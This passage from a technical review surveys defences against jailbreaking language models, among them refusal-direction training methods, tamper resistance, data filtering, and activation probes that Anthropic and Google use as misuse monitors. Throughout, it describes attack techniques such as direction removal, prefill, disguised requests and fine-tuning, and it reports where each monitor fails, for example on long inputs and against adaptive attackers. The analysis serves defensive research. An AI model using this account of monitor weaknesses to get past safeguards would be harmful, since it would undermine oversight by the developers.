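The result of a test can also depend on small choices in how the attack is configured. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), an attack succeeded against circuit breakers 2% of the time in one configuration and 12% in another. Against a rival defence, the same configurations succeeded 20% and 2% of the time, so which defence looked better depended on the configuration used.

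Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more weaknesses in circuit breakers while testing their own defence in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. Disguising requests as programming tasks succeeded 45.7% of the time against a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers. Removing a refusal direction succeeded 48.0% of the time when the direction was computed from the original model, but only 1.2% of the time when it was computed from the defended model.

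Xie and colleagues also report that circuit breakers cut Llama 3 8B's score on the GSM8K maths problems from 75.44 to 42.84. The lower score is probably a copying error, because their GSM8K and MMLU results for Llama 3 with circuit breakers match their results for Mistral 7B to two decimal places. A 33-point drop on GSM8K would also have lowered Zou and colleagues' six-test average by over five points, but that average fell by only half a point.

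### Teaching a model to refuse without the direction

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. This can take a lot of computation, because finding a single attack prompt may require thousands of runs of the model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method called ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training. If most jailbreaks work by weakening that direction, removing it should simulate many of them at once.

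To check the premise, they collected successful prompts from four kinds of attack and reran them while holding the refusal direction at its usual level for harmful requests. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks.

ReFAT trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. With probability $p$, it removes the refusal direction while the model processes a harmful request:

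$$L = -\,p\,\log P(\text{refusal}\mid \text{harmful, direction removed}) - (1-p)\log P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmful}) - \log P(\text{answer}\mid\text{harmless})$$

The first term is large when the model fails to refuse with the refusal direction removed. The second keeps ordinary refusals working, and the third discourages the model from refusing everything. ReFAT recomputes the direction every few steps because training changes the activations. After training, the model runs with the direction left in place.

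The table gives attack success rates before and after ReFAT. The last column shows how often direction removal worked after ordinary refusal training on the same data.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Automated rewriting | Direction removal | Direction removal, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% → 13.3% | 29.9% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 10.4% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% → 16.6% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 70.0% |
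| Gemma 7B | 61.4% → 11.6% | 38.4% → 8.8% | 92.8% → 18.8% | 44.2% |

Training Llama 3 on more examples of refusals did little to protect it against removal of the refusal direction, but training it with that direction removed helped a great deal. Other abilities declined only slightly, with MMLU scores falling by at most 0.7 points. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%, and the rates for the other two models barely changed.

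ReFAT needs about 50% more forward runs of the model than ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues say it needs 1,700 times fewer runs than one older form of adversarial training, counting both forward runs and the backward runs that compute weight changes. But their figures give that ratio only for forward runs, and the ratio for both kinds combined is about 1,000.

Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama 3, often by getting it to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied text, since their harmless requests were in standard English.

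The study included no new attack designed specifically for ReFAT. The direction-removal test is demanding, but the model had trained for it. None of the five attacks in the main evaluation involved fine-tuning. The results also haven't been independently confirmed. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left the method out of their comparison because ReFAT had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results.

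### Removing the direction at random

In September 2025, Xie and colleagues published DeepRefusal, a method that removes the refusal direction at random places in the model during training. For each example, it selects each layer with a probability of one half, then each token position within the selected layers with the same probability, so it removes the direction at any given layer and position about a quarter of the time. The model can't learn to rely on the direction in one fixed part of the network, because no part is always left intact.

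DeepRefusal also trains against prefill attacks. Some training examples include the opening of a harmful answer, and the model has to switch to a refusal.

Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama 3 8B. These are the attack success rates:

| Training | Direction removal | Prefill | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 83.5% | 82.7% | 62% |
| With harmful openings only | 77.7% | 3.0% | 50% |
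| With random removal only | 0.0% | 83.7% | 50% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2% |

Each part of the training protected the model from the attack it imitated but did almost nothing against the other attack. Only the combination gave strong protection against suffix attacks, which neither part imitated directly. A model that can refuse without its usual refusal direction may still be unable to stop complying once it has started.

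The main claim is that attack success fell by about 95% across four models, but there were large exceptions. Disguising requests as programming tasks still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral 7B, and removing the refusal direction worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B.

The side effects are harder to judge. Llama 3's MMLU score barely changed, but its conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Xie and colleagues say that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase refusals of harmless requests, but they give no rates for the original models. Raising the probability of removal from one half to one did increase Llama 3's refusals of harmless requests, from 28.5% to 49.5%.

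DeepRefusal computes its refusal direction once, before training starts. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, attacks that removed the direction succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3. Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. The higher figure leaves the value of recomputing the direction in doubt, though it isn't a failed replication, because the two procedures differ in other ways.

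Xie and colleagues gave attackers some knowledge of the defence by letting them compute a fresh direction from the trained model. They also tried several other ways of constructing the direction, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time on Llama 3. Coalson and Hong found the defence weaker on the same base model. Their attacks succeeded 16.0% of the time when they removed a direction found by averaging, and 37.5% when they removed one found by searching. The two studies used different requests and may have used different trained copies, but a defence that holds only in its developers' own tests isn't dependable. Xie and colleagues explicitly left fine-tuning attacks out of their study.

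### Fail-closed alignment

A safety system fails closed if it still blocks access when part of it breaks. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open. Although refusal involves many directions, heads and features, removing one direction is often enough to disable it. In February 2026 they proposed a training method meant to give a model several ways to refuse, each of which works without the others.

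The method repeats a short loop:

1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, using the search that Wollschläger and colleagues developed.
2. Add it to the list of directions found so far.
3. Remove every direction on the list while the model processes harmful requests, and train it to refuse anyway.
4. At the same time, train it to answer harmless requests as the original model would, with nothing removed.

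Coalson and Hong ran the loop ten times for each model and kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of 50 requests. The third step uses the formula

$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are directions at right angles that together cover everything on the list.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 2), the first direction found is (1, 0, 0), and the second points along (1, 1, 0). Removing only the second leaves (1, −1, 2), which still has a component of 1 along the first direction. The model could keep using that component to refuse without learning anything new. Removing both leaves (0, 0, 2), so any refusal has to use other directions.

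Coalson and Hong tested five models against six prompt-level attacks. For each model, the table shows the attacks' average success rate, the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model answered, and its average accuracy on six general tests.

| Model | Attack success | Dangerous-sounding requests answered | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 58.5% → 57.9% |
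| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 61.2% → 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 67.5% → 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 68.4% → 68.0% |

The paper reports 88.5% average compliance with harmless requests, but that figure combines requests that sound dangerous with ordinary ones, which models almost always answer. On the dangerous-sounding requests alone, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. There are only 50 of these, so each one changes a model's compliance rate by two percentage points, but the drops for Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B are too large to dismiss.

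Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate of the five defences compared, at 1.6%. The next best defence, at 2.1%, searches at each training step for the most damaging change to the activations. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the second defence answered fewer harmless requests and needed over five times as much computation per training step. DeepRefusal came third, at 3.3%.

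The trade-off is clearer on a newer model, Granite 4.1 8B. DeepRefusal lowered average attack success from 46.0% to 0.7%, and fail-closed alignment lowered it to 1.9%. But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

Three of the six prompt-level attacks searched for prompts against each defended model, which is a much better test than reusing prompts found on the original model. Attackers who computed a new refusal direction from the defended model and removed it succeeded 2.5% of the time on average across four models. The worst case was Llama 3, where removing a direction found by searching succeeded 17% of the time, down from 93% before the training.

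Some attacks still succeeded, including one that scrambles the wording of a request, which worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Prefill attacks succeeded on 83.5% to 87.5% of requests to the defended Llama 3, which had the best result against prompt-level attacks. This fits the DeepRefusal experiment, where removing directions did not teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need separate training to learn this.

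They tested only models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, and warn that refusal may work differently in reasoning models. They reported no tests against fine-tuning.

### One direction at a time or all together

To test whether removing all the earlier directions matters, Coalson and Hong trained another version of Llama 3 in which each round removed only the newest direction. They then removed the ten directions found during training, one after another, and measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose from 0% to 1% in the fail-closed model and from 0% to 97% in the other. On Gemma 2 2B, removing all the directions together during training also reduced the average success of prompt-level attacks to about a fifth of its level when training removed one direction at a time.

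The gap on Llama 3 is large, but the test favours the fail-closed method. By its final round, that method trains the model to refuse with all ten directions removed, which is the same condition the test uses. The other version was never trained under that condition. The 17% success rate after removing a newly found direction better indicates what an attacker could do. Letting the attacker remove several new directions from the finished model would be a harder test.

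When Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions to the fail-closed Llama 3's activations during harmless requests, only five made the model refuse more than 20% of them, and only three made it refuse more than 90%. The last five directions found were almost inactive on every kind of prompt. The model still refused with all ten removed, so it must have learned some other way to refuse, which Coalson and Hong suspect is non-linear.

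There is better evidence that the first five directions add real redundancy. Prompt-level attacks weakened all five, but by different amounts. Two kinds of attack cut the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%. Enough of the signal survived for the model to keep refusing most of the time.

Coalson and Hong also switched off individual neurons that seemed important for safety. Three of the four original models complied with at least 85% of harmful requests after losing less than 8% of their general accuracy. The defended models lost about 19% before any of them complied that often. An attacker could still break the refusals this way, but the resulting model would be less capable.

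### Training against fine-tuning

All of these methods leave the model's knowledge in place and change how it refuses. Fine-tuning on harmful answers trains against every way of refusing at once. Several independent refusal directions might slow this attack, but there is no strong reason to expect them to stop it.

Tamper-resistant training takes on fine-tuning directly. One well-known version comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025). During training, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less:

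$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $A(\theta)$ is the weights after attack $A$, and the average is over many simulated attacks. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. In effect, the developer is looking for weights that make it hard to retrain the model to behave harmfully.

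Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But the attacks simulated during training can cover only a small part of what a real attacker might try. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the method with knowledge of how it worked and found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat it.

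Che and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The methods they tested included tamper-resistant training and a version of circuit breaking.

More recent results are somewhat better. In TamperBench (2026), Hossain and colleagues compared defences under several kinds of tampering, adjusting each attack to each model. They identified the method from *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* as a leading defence among those added after pretraining. The method did well relative to other defences, which doesn't mean it would stop a determined attacker.

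### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Tamper-resistant training protects the model's refusal behaviour, while filtering the pretraining data reduces the harmful knowledge an attacker could extract. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can't explain how to do it, even if an attack stops it from refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. The models did much worse on questions about that material, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker who knew about the filtering would. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, far more than models protected after pretraining could withstand.

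In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew. In the largest models they trained, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Those models were small by commercial standards, so the trend may not hold for the larger models that companies sell.

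O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model.

Filtering training data also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out specialised work on pathogens without losing much that ordinary users need. Hacking is harder to separate, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit the flaw or fix it. Fraud and harassment need hardly any specialised knowledge, so for those a developer still depends on the model refusing.

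## Detecting misuse from a model's activations

Companies that monitor conversations for misuse usually have a second language model read the text, which can add a lot to the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the model being monitored has already computed.

Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model represents at each layer. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each described using probes to guard commercial models.

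### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe turns the activations at one token into a probability that the conversation is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list with one weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, if $x$ is (2, 1), $w$ is (1.5, −1) and $b$ is −1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73.

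Like the refusal direction, $w$ is a single direction in the activations. The refusal direction comes from subtracting one average from another, but developers find $w$ by training the probe on many conversations labelled harmful or harmless. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels as well as possible.

The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. Reading all of them takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe uses so little computation that the developer can check every token of every conversation.

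### Preventing false alarms from single tokens

A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong. One chemical name in a homework question might produce a high score, and if the software stops the answer at the first high score, the student gets nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over the latest 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

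Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. Without averaging, the probe would give a probability of harm above 99.9% at that token. The average score is −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. A harmful passage usually produces high scores for many tokens in a row, so it still raises the average. In live use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

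Training a probe to judge unfinished answers raises another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange (a request and its answer). Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to nerve agents and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight in training that depends on its current score:

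$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

If an exchange had only two tokens, with scores of −3 and 3, the first would get 0.2% of the weight and the second 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of attacks that got past the probe, and using both worked best. Probes that read every layer also did better than probes that read fewer. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a test on stored jailbreak attempts.

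### Combining a probe with a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a probe as the first of two checks against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is answering. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the text. The final decision uses a roughly equal mix of the two scores.

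The probe doesn't refuse the exchanges it flags but sends them to a classifier that checks them more closely, so Anthropic can set a low threshold without refusing many innocent users. On real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges.

The probe also improves the final decision. Cunningham and colleagues compared several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (tests in which people try to break the system). The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and better than a classifier about a third the size. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers. The probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings of the exchanges differed more than the two text classifiers' rankings did, so one could more often catch what the other missed.

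The probe wouldn't be a good replacement for the classifier, however, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### What the improvements amount to

Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of production traffic in a month-long trial ending on 1 January 2026. The company had reported 0.38% for its previous system in 2025.

Some of those refusals will be correct, but real attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. If ten million exchanges included 100 such attempts and the new system stopped them all, its other 4,900 refusals would affect people who had done nothing wrong. At the older rate, there would be 37,900 mistaken refusals.

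The comparison with 0.38% overstates the probe's contribution, though. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the previous design and tested two intermediate ones. The table converts their refusal rates to refusals per ten million exchanges and scales compute use so that the rebuilt design is 100.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals per ten million | Serious attacks found per 100,000 attempts |
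|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, with separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 7,300 | 1.87 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 3,800 | 0.89 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 3,600 | 0.88 |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | 5,000 | 0.51 |

The rebuilt version of the old design refused far fewer exchanges than the original, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs little compute.

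Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the most compute-intensive system in the table. Compared with the previous design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The step that introduced the probe reduced compute by a factor of about eight. The earlier savings came from checking most exchanges with a small classifier, from newer models and from more efficient software.

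### How much the red-teaming shows

In over 1,700 hours of testing, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system. They found only one serious attack, defined as one that gets the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in the required detail.

These attack counts are too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. Testers found five serious attacks in 569,000 attempts on the version with two text classifiers, and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier rate, the expected number on the final system is about 1.7. If the two systems were equally strong, testers would find one or none about half the time.

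Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, which is another reason for caution. That version had no probe, so the jailbreaks don't show that the final system is vulnerable. But they show that a clean result from bounty hunters doesn't rule out jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers would find.

Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the software around the classifiers sometimes worked as jailbreaks. No improvement to the probe would have prevented these.

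### Harmful requests in very long inputs

Anthropic shortened the stored exchanges in its probe comparisons to at most 20,000 tokens. Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and a harmful request can be a tiny part of an input that long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe trained on short inputs could fail almost completely on long ones.

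Researchers built probes to detect requests for hacking help in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because a request to exploit a security flaw looks much like a request to fix one. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short inputs, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole input. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and harmless program code scores −1 per token. Adding ten tokens of code to the request gives an average of about 8, but adding 100,000 gives about −1, almost the same as for code alone.

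The probe could instead keep a running average and use its highest value, so that harmless text elsewhere can't cancel out a harmful passage. But a long harmless input gives the probe many more chances to raise a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues found that this version flagged 13.6% of ordinary long inputs and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Their new designs first pass the activations through a small neural network. One, called MultiMax, has several scoring units. Each unit $h$ has its own learned direction $v_h$ and uses only its highest-scoring token:

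$$f = \sum_h \max_j\,(v_h\cdot y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the network's output at token $j$. Another design calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest as the score. This keeps some of the protection against alarms triggered by a single token without letting the rest of the input dilute the score.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the highest-scoring versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it had produced designs similar to MultiMax.

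The table compares the shares of false alarms and missed attacks. The last column covers harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary long inputs | Missed, long attacks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the input | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
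| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Design from the automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The ten-token design, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests, largely solves the problem of length but still misses over 40% of the rewritten attacks. These misses barely raise its overall error score of 2.6%, because the score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a product in which attacks are rare, but it means a design can have a low overall error and still let many attacks through.

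The poor result for the running average may not apply to Anthropic's probe. Anthropic also uses a running average, but it trains the probe on smoothed scores and reads every layer. Kramár and colleagues tested only probes that read one layer.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe's decision stands when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. In Anthropic's system, the probe can clear an exchange by itself but can't refuse one without the classifier's score.

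When the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. A version that passed on fewer cases still beat Flash, at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

The paper also says that one of its probes outperforms every language model it tested, but its main results don't support this. Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%, while the best probe, which was trained on long inputs, had 2.38%. The probe is still very useful because it comes this close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

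Google has put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that customers use. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite work arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible. So the probes should catch many careless or unskilled attackers with little computation, but a determined attacker may still get through.

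### Detecting the jailbreak itself

Anthropic's and Google's probes look for harmful subject matter. Academic groups have also tried to detect the change a jailbreak prompt makes to a model's activations.

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two signals at once, a toxic concept and a jailbreak concept. To find the toxic concept, the researchers pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtract the activations at the last token, and find the main direction in which the pairs differ. They find the jailbreak concept in the same way, using jailbreak prompts and plain harmful ones. In one model, the toxic direction matched words such as "toxic" and "danger", and the jailbreak direction matched words such as "sure" and "yes".

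JBShield flags a prompt only if both the toxic signal and the jailbreak signal are strong. A plain harmful request should activate only the toxic signal, and the model can refuse it without help. When JBShield flags a jailbreak, it strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal so that the model writes its own refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested nine kinds of attack on five open-weight models. Detection was 95% accurate on average, and the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%.

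These results depend on the model still representing a jailbreak prompt as harmful. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does, but Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks often weaken this representation. JBShield also needs 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak, which a defender won't have for a new kind.

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, showed that the defence failed against attackers who knew how it worked. They then built a replacement that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. If $f$ is this list of numbers, $\mu$ is the average list for harmless prompts and $\Sigma$ describes how those prompts usually vary, the distance from the harmless group is:

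$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The detector calculates the prompt's distance from the group of plain harmful prompts in the same way, and raises an alarm if the prompt is far from both groups.

If each prompt were described by a single number, $d$ would be its distance from a group's average divided by that group's usual spread. Suppose harmless prompts average 0.3 with a spread of 0.05, and harmful ones average −0.4 with a spread of 0.1. A prompt that scores 0 is six spreads from the harmless average and four from the harmful average, so it is unusual for both groups. The jailbreaks that had evaded JBShield fell into this kind of gap between the groups. Their median distance from the nearer group was 7.1, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts.

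The new detector caught all 164 of those jailbreaks when Derya and Sunar set it to flag 5% of legitimate prompts. In a test of the nine kinds of attack from the JBShield study, it caught every example of five kinds. It caught only 58% of the fluent prompts that another language model had refined, while JBShield's accuracy on them was 77%. These prompts look much like harmless ones in the model's activations.

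Attackers with full knowledge of the new detector succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 53% against JBShield, and needed about 13 times as many search steps. Derya and Sunar suggest this is because weakening refusal conflicts with looking harmless. That explanation is puzzling, because harmless prompts don't trigger refusal either, and Arditi and colleagues found that a successful suffix lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless prompts. The low success rate might instead reflect the limits of the search used. All the tests used one model, Llama 3 8B.

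The false alarms would be a serious problem in a public service. At a 5% rate, the detector would flag 500,000 of every ten million legitimate prompts, a hundred times as many as Anthropic's refusals. When Derya and Sunar reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, the detector caught 81% of the 164 jailbreaks. It might still work as a first stage that sends suspicious prompts to a better classifier.

### Traces in models with no refusals

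A detector can also find jailbreaks in models that have no refusal training. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight open-weight models, including three base models and one with its refusals removed. They stacked the activations for many prompts into a three-dimensional block, indexed by prompt, token and position in the activation vector, and compressed it into 20 patterns. A small classifier then used the strength of each pattern to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones.

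The classifiers worked well in all the models, often from the early layers onwards. Base models haven't learned to refuse, so at least some of what the classifiers detect must be separate from the suppression of refusal. They may be detecting the style of the prompts, since the jailbreaks were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore the rules, which a person could recognise from the wording. Comparing these classifiers with one that reads only the text would show how much the activations add.

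Kadali and Papalexakis also used the classifiers to block jailbreaks. In the Llama 3.1 8B model without refusals, they skipped any layer where the classifier gave a high probability of a jailbreak. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only the attention parts of those layers blocked 61 and preserved 92.

"Blocked" includes garbled or cut-short answers, so the model may have lost the ability to answer rather than detected a reason to refuse. Kadali and Papalexakis didn't test optimised attacks, and many of the prompts that still worked used personas that repeated their instructions throughout. Skipping random layers would be a useful control because, as the authors caution, a layer where jailbreaks are easy to detect doesn't necessarily cause them to work.

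### Detection without an explanation

The same caution applies to the probes in commercial systems. Developers can build a probe without tracing a circuit, and its weights show which direction in the activations is associated with the label "harmful", but not how the model computed those activations or whether the model uses that direction when deciding to refuse.

The automated search for Gemini probes illustrates that researchers can build a working detector with little understanding of how it works. Late in the search, the best programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which Kramár and colleagues attribute partly to their own instructions asking for crazy ideas. The researchers could still measure how well the programs detected attacks.

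Developers also use methods that look further into a model's computation, but for purposes other than detecting misuse. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Such analysis tries to explain particular behaviours before release, whereas a monitor has to judge every conversation within a fraction of a second.

A probe can detect misuse even if no one can explain why it works, but its developers then have little basis for predicting where it will fail. Google's researchers discovered the problem with long inputs by testing them. If a probe has learned to recognise a writing style that harmful requests usually have, developers can't tell this from its accuracy on familiar attacks, and it may miss a harmful request written in a different style.

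### Who can turn the monitor off

Like other safeguards outside the model, a probe helps only when the developer or a host that wants the protection runs the model. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model without the probe.

The same limit applies to the defence that Kadali and Papalexakis tried on the Llama model without refusals. A company that hosts such a model for others could still train a probe on its activations, but it would need a separate probe for each model, because a direction that indicates harm in one model's activations need not indicate harm in another's.
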